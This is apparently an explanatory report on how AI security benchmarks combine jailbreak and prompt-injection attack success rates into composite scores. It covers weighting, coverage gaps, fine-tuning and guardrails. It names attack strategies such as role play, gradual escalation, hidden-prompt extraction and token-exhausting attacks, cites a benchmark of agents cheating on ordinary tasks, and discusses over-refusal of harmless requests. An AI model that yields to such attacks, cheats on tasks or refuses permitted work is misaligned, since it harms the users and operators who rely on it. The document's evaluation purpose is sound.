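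| Model | Changed items | Scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |

The three averages are almost identical, but Llama's worst-case score is about 14 points below those of the other two models. Llama also scored nearly the same on the changed items as in the scenarios, so publishing those two results separately wouldn't have revealed this gap. It must have failed on one version of some items and on a different version of others.

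Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points below the average. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, since a model whose replies vary at random will tend to do badly on at least one of several versions. A person who checked a sample of the changed items and scenarios also found that 17% of them no longer tested the same harm.

In the same project, a developer's higher score on one subject can offset its lower score on another. In one view of the dashboard, xAI scores 59.6 overall and the Chinese developer Z.ai scores 59.3, but xAI is 10 points ahead on cyberattacks and 7 points behind on harmful manipulation.

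### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same models

In their May 2026 study for Cisco, Conley and Chang compared two broad categories of attack, single-turn and multi-turn. Besides the 2,006 single prompts per model, their team made 6,986 multi-turn attacks on the same 15 closed models, about 466 on each. The table shows nine of the models in order of single-turn ASR. Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice because switching on its reasoning mode made a large difference.

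| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The models rank quite differently on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest single-turn ASRs, but nine of the 15 models had lower multi-turn ASRs than it did. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn ASR, although a third of the single-turn prompts worked on it. Cisco reports that in an earlier study of eight open models, multi-turn ASRs were 2 to 10 times as high as single-turn ones. All three Nova models, by contrast, had lower ASRs on multi-turn attacks than on single-turn ones.

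Sampling error can't explain differences this large. The multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, with about 4.8 attacks in each, and attacks in the same conversation may succeed or fail together. But even if each conversation counts as only one independent observation, leaving about 97 per model, the 16.8-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite is larger than its margin of error of about 10 points.

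The gap between a model's two rates is harder to interpret. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, so no model is safer against multi-turn attackers than against single-turn attackers with the same goals. Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn ASR therefore suggests that the attacks in the two tests had different goals, or that the multi-turn attacks were poorly suited to this model. The goals probably did differ. In the single-turn test, the content types with the highest ASRs were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and the extraction of hidden prompts.

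The multi-turn ASR is also measured per attack, not per conversation. With 4.8 attacks per conversation, Nova 2 Lite's ASR of 7.89% could mean that at least one attack succeeded in anywhere from about 8% to 38% of conversations.

Conley and Chang break the multi-turn results down by five strategies, such as role play and gradual escalation. Averaged over the 15 models, the strategies look fairly similar, with ASRs from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role play. But within each strategy, the most exposed model's ASR was 80 to 89 points higher than the least exposed model's. Conley and Chang conclude that a model's overall multi-turn ASR can hide a weakness to one strategy.

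These gaps are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the models' overall multi-turn ASRs are already 80 points apart. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly under all five strategies, which is enough to produce a large gap in each. Comparing one model's results across strategies would give better evidence. Conley and Chang report that these results vary noticeably even for models with a low overall ASR.

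The breakdown by subject is less reliable. ASRs for all models together ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, but many categories had only about five attacks per model, too few to identify a particular model's weakest subject. All the rates depend on Cisco's curated prompts and on verdicts from its existing test process, which Conley and Chang didn't recheck.

### Equal weights are still weights

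Cisco's public leaderboard combines the two kinds of attack. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced it, explain that single-turn and multi-turn resistance each make up half of a model's score. Expressed as an ASR, the formula is

composite ASR = w × single-turn ASR + (1 − w) × multi-turn ASR

with w, the weight of single-turn attacks, equal to 0.5. Applied to the rates in the May study, the formula gives 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 21.0% for Nova 2 Lite. (These composites are new calculations from the published rates, not scores taken from the leaderboard.) GPT-5.4 therefore ranks as the safer model.

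That ranking depends on w, the weight given to single-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 is 31.31 points better on single-turn attacks, and Nova 2 Lite is 16.79 points better on multi-turn attacks. The two composites are equal when w = 16.79 ÷ (31.31 + 16.79), or about 0.35, and Nova 2 Lite ranks higher when w is below that. A company whose chatbot holds long conversations might reasonably choose a w that low, while one whose system accepts a single request at a time might set w close to 1.

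Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite are a real counterpart to the invented models A and B. Their composites are almost equal, at 45.7% and 46.2%, but Gemini is weak against multi-turn attacks and Nova Lite against single prompts. The leaderboard's verbal grades can also hide such weaknesses. A resistance of 50% to 69% counts as "Fair", so Gemini's composite resistance of 54.3% would earn that grade, although nearly three quarters of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. Each model's entry on the leaderboard shows both rates, but the ranking doesn't.

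Sambamoorthy and colleagues describe the equal weighting as holistic but give no other reason for it. The European Commission's 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* points out that equal weights are still weights and can disguise the lack of any evidence for choosing them. It also explains that weights in an average express trade-offs. With equal weights, a one-point fall in single-turn ASR makes up for a one-point rise in multi-turn ASR. If w is 0.35, the same fall makes up for a rise of only about half a point.

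Sometimes the weights hardly affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower ASR than GPT-5.4 in both tests, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. It also ranks above Nova 2 Lite unless single-turn attacks count for less than about 9%. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests how well models run an online shop, tried three sets of weights for business results, reliability and continuity. The top four models and the last one kept their places under all three, and only adjacent models in the middle changed order. Publishers of security scores can easily run the same check.

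### Weights that nobody chose

A tester who simply adds up all successes and divides by all attempts has also chosen weights, perhaps without noticing. In the Cisco study, 30,090 of the 37,076 attempts were single prompts, so pooling would give single-turn attacks about 81% of the weight. The effect on five of the models is large:

| Model | Equal weights | All attempts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.7% | 6.9% |
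| Nova 2 Lite | 21.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.7% | 28.5% |
| Nova Lite | 46.2% | 57.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 61.2% | 44.4% |

With equal weights, Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite are almost tied, but after pooling, Nova Lite's ASR is twice as high as Gemini's. Grok is also no longer the worst of the five. The 81% reflects only how many prompts Cisco had of each kind. Single prompts are cheaper to run than conversations, so pooling will often give them more weight.

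The same thing happens within a single test. Copyright requests, for instance, count for a quarter of HarmBench's overall attack success rate, whether or not the buyer cares about copyright.

Averaging in stages gives each score in a small group more weight than each score in a large one. Emmerson and colleagues first average the scores for the changed versions of the items, then average that result with the scenario score. Each item has four changed versions and one scenario, so each scenario counts as much as four changed versions. With this weighting, Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 73.7 and Qwen 3.7 Flash 72.3. If the scenario and the four changed versions all counted equally, Qwen would lead with 77.1 to Gemini's 74.6. There are good arguments for giving the scenarios extra weight, since they are closer to real use, but the order of these two models depends on it.

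A composite score can also give something double weight when two of its components measure nearly the same thing. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four sub-scores into a composite safety score. Two of them have a correlation of 0.996 across the 12 models tested, and the paper warns that the composite therefore counts the attack success rate twice. But highly correlated components aren't always redundant. The European Commission gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 but could still represent different aspects of adopting technology. Likewise, resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injection might rise together across models while protecting a buyer from different kinds of damage.

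A component's influence on the ranking depends on how much the models differ on it. If attack success rates range from 1% to 3% for prompt injection and from 10% to 60% for jailbreaks, an equally weighted average will rank the models almost entirely by jailbreaks. Some publishers avoid this by rescaling each component so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. But then a 2-point difference in prompt injection counts as much as a 50-point difference in jailbreaks, even if the smaller difference is due to chance.

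Rescaled scores also depend on which other models are in the comparison. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* rescales its sub-scores this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a composite of 100 because it was the best of the 12 models on all four sub-scores. It could get that score even if some attacks on it succeeded.

### Categories with a weight of zero

A category that the tester left out has a weight of zero in the average. If the test in the invented example had covered only the first three categories, model A would have an ASR of 2% and model B 9%. Model A would look clearly better, and no breakdown of the published results would reveal its weakness.

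In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks looked for such omissions in public benchmarks. They collected attacks from 932 papers, sorted them into 507 types, and drew up a grid of 24 cells, with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets: getting harmful content, taking control of a system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. The columns group attack techniques by the defence they get around.

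The researchers placed three well-known benchmarks on this map. HarmBench covers four cells, all in the row for harmful content, and two of those only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against models with tools, cover two more. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Three other jailbreak benchmarks add no new cells.

The paper's table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, although the paper describes the three main benchmarks as having no cells in common. A buyer who averaged the three scores would therefore give those two cells two thirds of the weight and give 18 other cells no weight.

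The 25% figure also depends on a weighting, because it counts every cell equally. If each cell is weighted by its number of attack types, the benchmarks cover about 80% of the map. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because some cells may contain few attack types only for lack of research. Neither figure measures the share of real attacks that the benchmarks cover.

Sorting attacks into cells also takes judgement. Two people who classified the same sample agreed on the cell 86% of the time. The researchers found no attack type for five of the cells, yet two of the benchmarks test one of those five.

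Which cells are empty matters more to a buyer. None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks of this kind have made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. A company that pays by the token could face a very large bill. The benchmarks also omit techniques that interfere with a model's internal workings. Many of these require access that customers of a rented model don't have, so a weight of zero may be right for them but not for a buyer who runs an open model.

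The audit covers only public benchmarks, and those that have appeared since don't necessarily fill the gaps. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark from October 2026 draws on a scheme of 17 attack mechanisms, but Maple and colleagues limit it to single-turn attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared prompt injection benchmarks and found that the larger ones don't always cover more kinds of attack. Most concentrate on plainly visible instructions that arrive in one piece. Several benchmarks together can cover most individual attack properties but still leave many combinations of them untested.

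Cisco's composite has gaps as well. Conley and Chang acknowledge that their prompts may under-represent attacks that involve tools or develop over a long period.

### Profanity and a leaked password

Averaging is hardest to justify when the categories contain different kinds of harm. Suppose a bank's chatbot faces 1,000 attempts to make it swear and 10 attempts to make it reveal a password. The bank then switches to a new version of the model:

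| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts to make it swear | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Successful attempts to get a password | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Pooled ASR | 19.9% | 10.4% |

The pooled ASR has almost halved, but the chatbot has revealed five passwords instead of one. Weighting the two categories equally would expose the problem in this case, since the average ASR would rise from 15% to 30%. But it would also let a 10-point fall in swearing offset a 10-point rise in leaked passwords, which few banks would accept.

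Both rates are percentages, but they count successful attacks, which can differ enormously in the damage they do. Lonkar describes the same problem in software that reads financial documents. Standard error rates give every wrong character the same weight, but a wrong letter in a paragraph may be harmless, while a lost minus sign turns a payment out of an account into a payment in.

A buyer could use money as a common unit by multiplying the expected number of successful attacks in each category by the cost of one, then adding up the results. This works reasonably well for harms with known costs, such as a fraudulent refund. But a leaked password may cost anything from nothing to millions of dollars, depending on what it opens. The cost of swearing depends on the audience, and a publisher of children's books might worry about it more than a bank. Other harms fall on people outside the company,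 who may disagree with the buyer's estimate of what those harms cost.

A publisher that ranks models for everyone can't know how much harm each type of attack would do to each reader, so its weights will be wrong for many of them. Some buyers will also decide that no reduction in swearing could make up for more leaked passwords. For cases like this, the European Commission advises against averages and recommends a method in which a good score in one category can't offset a bad score in another.

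## Can a single number be made informative?

A good score on swearing shouldn't make up for leaked passwords, but a buyer with one afternoon to choose a model won't study seventeen separate tables. If no publisher offers a total score, the buyer will probably improvise one, perhaps by reading only the first column or repeating a headline. When a new tracker of AI agents' behavior appeared in December, Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, summarized it as showing large differences between models, with open models doing worst. Readers can at least check a composite score if its weights are published.

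A total score also varies less by chance than the category scores behind it. Suppose a model has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 5% in each of 20 attack categories, and the tester runs 100 attacks in each. The 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 4.3 percentage points for a single category but only 1.0 point for all 2,000 attacks together. A buyer who compares models category by category will see many differences that are due only to chance.

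Many safety tests also overlap. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used a method from educational testing that estimates a few underlying traits from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Three traits explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it deals with harm that depends on context. A single score still can't show how a model does on all three, because a strict model that often states falsehoods can get the same total as a lax one that is usually truthful.

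A public ranking may also put pressure on developers, because customers and journalists can quote a last place more easily than a weakness in one test out of many. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI's minimum standard consists entirely of defences that competing developers already use, so a developer at the bottom can't easily call it unrealistic. But the pressure applies only to what the ranking measures, and some developers may improve their score without improving much else.

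### Counting harmless requests as well

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis is the strongest recent attempt at a single number. It combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and the company developed the fifth itself to check whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. Besides harmful requests, the index includes harmless ones on the same subjects. The score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. In its simplest form, such a mean is

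score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

with w above 0.5.

Older results from *FORTRESS* (2025) show how much w can matter. The test gives each model a risk score for harmful replies and an over-refusal score for refusing harmless requests. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The last two columns of this table subtract each score from 100 and combine the results with two example weights. These combined scores are new calculations, not scores from the Safety Index. The last row adds an imaginary model that refuses everything.

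| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 37.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 80.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes o1 when w, the weight on refusal, exceeds about 0.69. The other two real models score below both whenever w exceeds about 0.28, so anyone who cares more about refusal than compliance would rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 above them.

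A weighted average can rank a useless model highly. With w at 0.8, the imaginary model scores 33 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. A harmonic mean, which is calculated from the reciprocals of the two rates, would give it zero. A buyer should therefore check which kind of mean a publisher uses as well as the weights. Scale Labs, which publishes the FORTRESS leaderboard, avoids the problem by ranking models on risk and showing the over-refusal score separately beside it.

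The right weight also varies between buyers, because wrongful refusals harm some of them far more than others. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless requests, with a wider safety margin than for its earlier models. It also designed the filters to block penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. These refusals would hardly affect a hospital, but a security firm might find the model useless for its main work.

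### What the Safety Index leaves out

Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the verdicts more reliable, since people are less likely to disagree about the right response than they are about, say, a paraphrased song lyric. It also leaves out much of what a buyer may worry about. The company and its partners drew up a list of five risk areas, and the index covers parts of only two:

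| Risk area | Examples covered now | Examples left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Help with cyberattacks | Malicious tool calls, extraction of safety policies |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons of mass destruction and explosives | Sexual images made without consent |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal or training data, model theft |
| Human–AI interaction | None | Deception, manipulative design, flattery |
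| Bias | None | Profiling, marginalisation |

The recruiter whose model reads hostile CVs needs to know about malicious tool calls and disclosure of personal data, but the index gives both zero weight. A high score is more relevant to a company that runs a public chatbot and wants to avoid helping someone build a weapon.

Leaving out a subject can change scores more than changing the model does. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), average safety scores varied by 34 points across models (52.4% to 86.2%) and by 71 points across subjects, from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that refuses to help with weapons will also protect personal data.

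Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models without safety filters, because an attacker could download an open model and run it that way. This is a sensible way to measure how much help criminals could get, but it is less useful to a company that plans to put an open model behind its own filters, which outside attackers couldn't switch off.

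### Other ways to combine the categories

A publisher doesn't have to use an average. The two invented models both have an average ASR of 9%, but model A has an ASR of 2% in three categories and 30% in the fourth, while model B has 9% in all four. Other rules would give the two models quite different scores.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 9% | 9% | Tie |
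| Highest ASR in any category | 30% | 9% | B |
| Geometric mean of resistance | 90.1% | 91.0% | B, narrowly |
| Geometric mean of ASR | 3.9% | 9.0% | A |
| No category above 10% | Fails | Passes | B |

The worst-category rule is appropriate when an attacker can find the weakest category and keep using it, and when a successful attack does the same damage in every category. It leaves out all the other results, so a model with an ASR of 30% in all four categories would tie with A. It is also sensitive to chance. A model with a true ASR of 5% in each of 20 categories will typically have a worst result near 9% if each category contains 100 attacks. With five attacks per category, as in much of Cisco's multi-turn test, a single success makes the worst result at least 20%.

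The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. The handbook on composite indicators by the European Commission and the OECD gives an example where this works well. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean is 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second.

The same method barely separates A from B, because 70% and 98% resistance are much closer in relative terms than 1 and 21. Ranking models this way is the same as ranking them by their chance of resisting one attack from each category, so it assumes an attacker who tries every category once and never returns to the one that worked. Using ASR instead of resistance is worse still, because low numbers pull a geometric mean down and A's three low rates make it look more than twice as safe as B.

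A pass mark in every category prevents a good result from offsetting a bad one. But the buyer has to be able to justify the mark, and small differences near it can change the result. If model B's true ASR is 9% in every category and each category contains 100 attacks, B will exceed a 10% mark in at least one category about three times out of four. Even with 1,000 attacks per category, it would fail about 40% of the time. A buyer who wants to accept models like B must set the mark well above 9% or run a much larger test.

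Grades are a less abrupt version of a pass mark. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives each system an overall grade on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". A grade looks less precise than a score with two decimal places, which suits results that MLCommons warns are substantially uncertain because of the choice of prompts, the judge's errors and variation in the model's replies.

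Finally, a buyer can estimate the expected loss by adding up this product for every category:

expected loss = attacks expected × ASR × cost of one success

Suppose a company expects 1,000 attacks a year in each of the first three categories, where each successful attack costs it $10, and 100 in the fourth, where each costs $1,000. Its expected annual loss is $30,600 with model A and $11,700 with model B. If attacks in the fourth category can't reach the company's system, the expected loss is $600 with A and $2,700 with B, so A is the better choice.

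Expected loss is still a weighted average, but the weights come from the buyer's situation. Each category's weight is its share of total exposure, where exposure is the expected number of attacks multiplied by the cost of a successful one. B has the lower expected loss when the fourth category makes up more than a quarter of total exposure.

The calculation assumes that the buyer can forecast the attacks, including any shift to the fourth category. It also treats a certain loss of $10,000 a year as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million. A small company could survive the yearly loss but perhaps not a loss of $10 million.

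### Why company ratings disagree

Investors have had a similar problem for longer. Rating agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as pollution and the treatment of workers, and the agencies often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies to find out why. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. The last column adds the equivalent for security scores:

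| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from company ratings | Equivalent in security scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency checks for a policy on working conditions, another counts incidents | Different attacks, numbers of attempts or judges |
| Scope | 38% | Only one agency considers lobbying | Only one index includes prompt injection |
| Weight | 6% | Working conditions count for more in one rating | Single-turn attacks count for half of one score and 81% of another |

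If security scores followed the same pattern, a publisher that tried several sets of weights would be checking only the smallest source of disagreement. The shares may well differ for language models, and weights can matter, as they did for GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite in the Cisco data. But a robust ranking should also hold when the judge changes or one test is removed.

The European Commission's handbook recommends that the builder of a composite score recalculate it many times with different components, scaling methods, weights and combining rules. Uncertainty analysis then measures how far each rank moves, and sensitivity analysis identifies the choices that cause most of the movement. A publisher of security scores could do the same and print a range beside each rank. A range such as "between second and sixth" would discourage a buyer from treating second place as meaningful.

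Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the company's scores in individual categories. An automated test that treats all models alike should mostly avoid this, but human testers might try harder to break a model they expect to be weak.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against making every agency that rates companies use the same method, because this would fix an imperfect measure in place, let companies manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They also found that the ratings contain useful information even though the agencies disagree, especially about the relationship with stock returns. The argument applies fairly well to security scores. A model that does well in several indexes, each with its own prompts and judge, is probably a safer choice than one that leads a single index, particularly if the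 developer could train the model for that index.

### Publishing results separately

Gray Swan has taken a different approach in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows results for each benchmark and no overall score. The tracker contains 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Of its 78 model reports, three from November 2026 include these results, where lower is better:

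| Model | Chemical weapons jailbreaks | Biological weapons jailbreaks | Cheating by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The third gives the share of runs in which a model cheated to complete an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. An average of the three would have no clear meaning. A buyer who only wants a model for unattended programming may reasonably look at the third column alone.

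Separate reporting makes missing results easier to notice. The full report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, compared with nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Averaging all the results in each report would compare the models on different sets of tests and favor the model with the fewest difficult ones. Any composite needs a rule for such gaps, such as using only the tests that all the models have taken.

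Even these separate figures are averages. The two weapons benchmarks each cover single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and the figure for cheating is a mean of 25 scenarios. Gray Swan also runs public contests, whose success rates are averages over attackers. In the November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 1,179 of the participants broke a model, but they averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a particular attacker would succeed.

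The drawback of separate results is that the buyer has to decide which ones matter. A large company may have specialists for this, while a small one may choose the model with low numbers on the most tests, which amounts to using a composite score with equal weights.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had proposed grading jailbreaks by severity. The criteria are the capabilities an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. The proposal follows the style of CVSS, a system that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

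Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for cyberattacks in mid-2026. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily attackers can obtain the technique.

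The sum determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. The assessor can raise the calculated level when it seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. These two rules limit how much one score can offset another. Some offsetting remains, because a jailbreak that greatly increases attackers' capabilities can still get a lower level if few people are likely to discover it.

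A severity level can also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At the time, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be at level zero, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

Averaging the levels would bring back the original problem. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Suppose the factor is five, and testers find four jailbreaks in each of two models. The first model has one at level 4 and three at level 0, while the second has all four at level 1. The average level is 1 for both, but the level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as one at level 1, and about 31 times as serious as all four together. A publisher should therefore report the number of jailbreaks at each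 level and how much effort went into looking for them, since a model may have few known jailbreaks only because testers did little to find them.

A jailbreak's severity is only part of its risk. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on the history of CVSS and two other systems for software flaws, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how to respond in its own circumstances. A buyer who knows the severity of a jailbreak still needs both kinds of information.

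### When the weights don't change the order

A buyer can safely use one number to choose between two models if every reasonable set of weights puts them in the same order. For a weighted average of two categories, the buyer only has to check the two ends of the range of weights they consider reasonable. The gap between the models changes linearly with the weight, so a model that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between. With more categories, the buyer has to check each extreme combination of weights.

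The order of GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite changed when single-turn attacks had a weight of about 0.35. GPT-5.4 is ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.8, but at 0.4 its lead is only about 2.5 points. If each conversation in the multi-turn test counts as one independent observation, the margin of error at that weight is about 6 points, so the order could be due to chance. At 0.6, the lead is 12 points and the margin about 4. A buyer who thinks the weight should be at least 0.6 can therefore rely on the composite to choose between these two models, at least for the attacks that Cisco tested.

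In the three Gray Swan benchmarks above, GPT-6.2 Astra has lower rates than GPT-6.2 Sol, which has lower rates than Gemini 4 Neon, so every weighted average gives the same order. The gaps between the two OpenAI models are less than one point and may be chance, while Gemini is at least 2.9 points behind both. None of the three covers prompt injection, so a company that wants an assistant to read its e-mail should look at Gray Swan's separate benchmark for prompt injection, where the order may be different.

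## Does a good score carry over to the system in use?

A tester scores a model in one setup. Before putting the same model into use, a buyer chooses its settings, writes instructions for it, connects it to tools and perhaps trains it further. Conley and Chang warn that their results do not fully represent finished products of this kind. A published attack success rate (ASR) can therefore be too high or too low for the buyer's system. Even an accurate ASR measures only how often attacks succeed in a test, which may not reflect how much harm the system causes in use.

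### One setting can halve the rate

xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with or without reasoning, a mode in which the model works through a problem before it answers. In Conley and Chang's study, its multi-turn ASR was 88.30% without reasoning and 43.47% with it, in otherwise identical tests. Even if each conversation counts as a single observation, the margin of error on this 45-point gap is only about 12 points. A buyer who chose the model for its score with reasoning, then switched reasoning off to get faster answers, would be using a model that gave in twice as often.

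Reasoning doesn't make every model more secure. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested 31 models with a benchmark called b3, some of them both with and without reasoning. Most of those tested both ways were harder to attack with reasoning on, but two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, were easier. A buyer therefore needs a score for the exact setting they will use. Conley and Chang want developers to publish how each setting they offer affects security.

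### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Companies often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) to handle a special task. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how this affects a safety score. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on each of two general collections of questions and answers, neither of which contained safety-related questions. Each training run made five passes through the data, and they repeated each run five times with different random seeds. After every pass, they sent the model 440 unsafe requests, and an automated judge counted how many it fulfilled.

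Fine-tuning substantially raised that share in every combination of model and data. Scores from repeated tests of the same model also varied more after fine-tuning. In the most extreme case, two training runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds produced Llama models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. A company that repeats its fine-tuning on a fresh copy of the model therefore can't assume that the old score still applies.

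To find the cause, the researchers had Llama answer the training questions and then trained it on its own answers. Its safety fell much less than it had with the human-written answers, so the unfamiliar content or format of those answers probably matters more than the training process alone.

The experiment covered small models and plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the effect may be smaller or larger for a big rented model. Some requests counted as fulfilled produced essentially harmless text. But the direction of the effect matches earlier work that Fraser and colleagues review, including an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful responses after training on harmless data. A buyer who fine-tunes a model should treat the published score as out of date.

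### Instructions, tools and hosting

The system message can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points, as it did in Beyer and colleagues' attack on Llama 3.1. Model rankings may change less. Bazinska and colleagues tested each model with a short system message and with a stricter one, and largely the same models came out best and worst.

A model's tools affect how much damage a successful attack can do. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) describes the tests run by Snyk, a company that sells security products. One test uses an HR assistant that can look up salaries. The lookup tool returns any employee's record, and only a written rule limits the model to looking up the person it is talking to. If the model breaks the rule, it leaks a colleague's salary. In a company whose database blocked such lookups, the same mistake would do no harm.

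Snyk reports separate results for four types of agent, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks, although its chatbot type has few tools or none. Scores run from 0 to 1,000, and lower is safer. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 91 as an HR agent, 100 as a coding agent, 108 as a personal assistant and 152 as a chatbot. Its overall score was 83, lower than all four. This is possible because Snyk calculates the overall score from types of harm instead of averaging the four agent scores. A buyer who read only the overall score would underestimate the measured risk in all four uses.

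A model's security can also depend on which company hosts it. Hosts sometimes store a model's numbers with less precision to save memory, and Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which a 2-bit version was easier to attack than 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Developers of closed models typically add guardrails on their own servers. As Bazinska and colleagues point out, a test of a closed model measures the developer's whole system, while a test of an open model measures the model alone. A buyer who gets the same model from another host should ask whether it comes with the same guardrails.

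### Guardrails and updates

A buyer's own guardrails can considerably reduce the attack success rate (ASR). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test of a competitor's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's programming assistant Codex. Of 720 prompt injection attempts, 19.03% succeeded when the model had full access to the computer, compared with 5.83% in Codex's Auto-review mode.

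A different guardrail may not give the same reduction, because the benefit depends on which attacks it blocks. Suppose 20% of attacks get past a model and 10% get past a filter. If the two fail independently, 2% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model, 10% get past both. Multiplying two published rates can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

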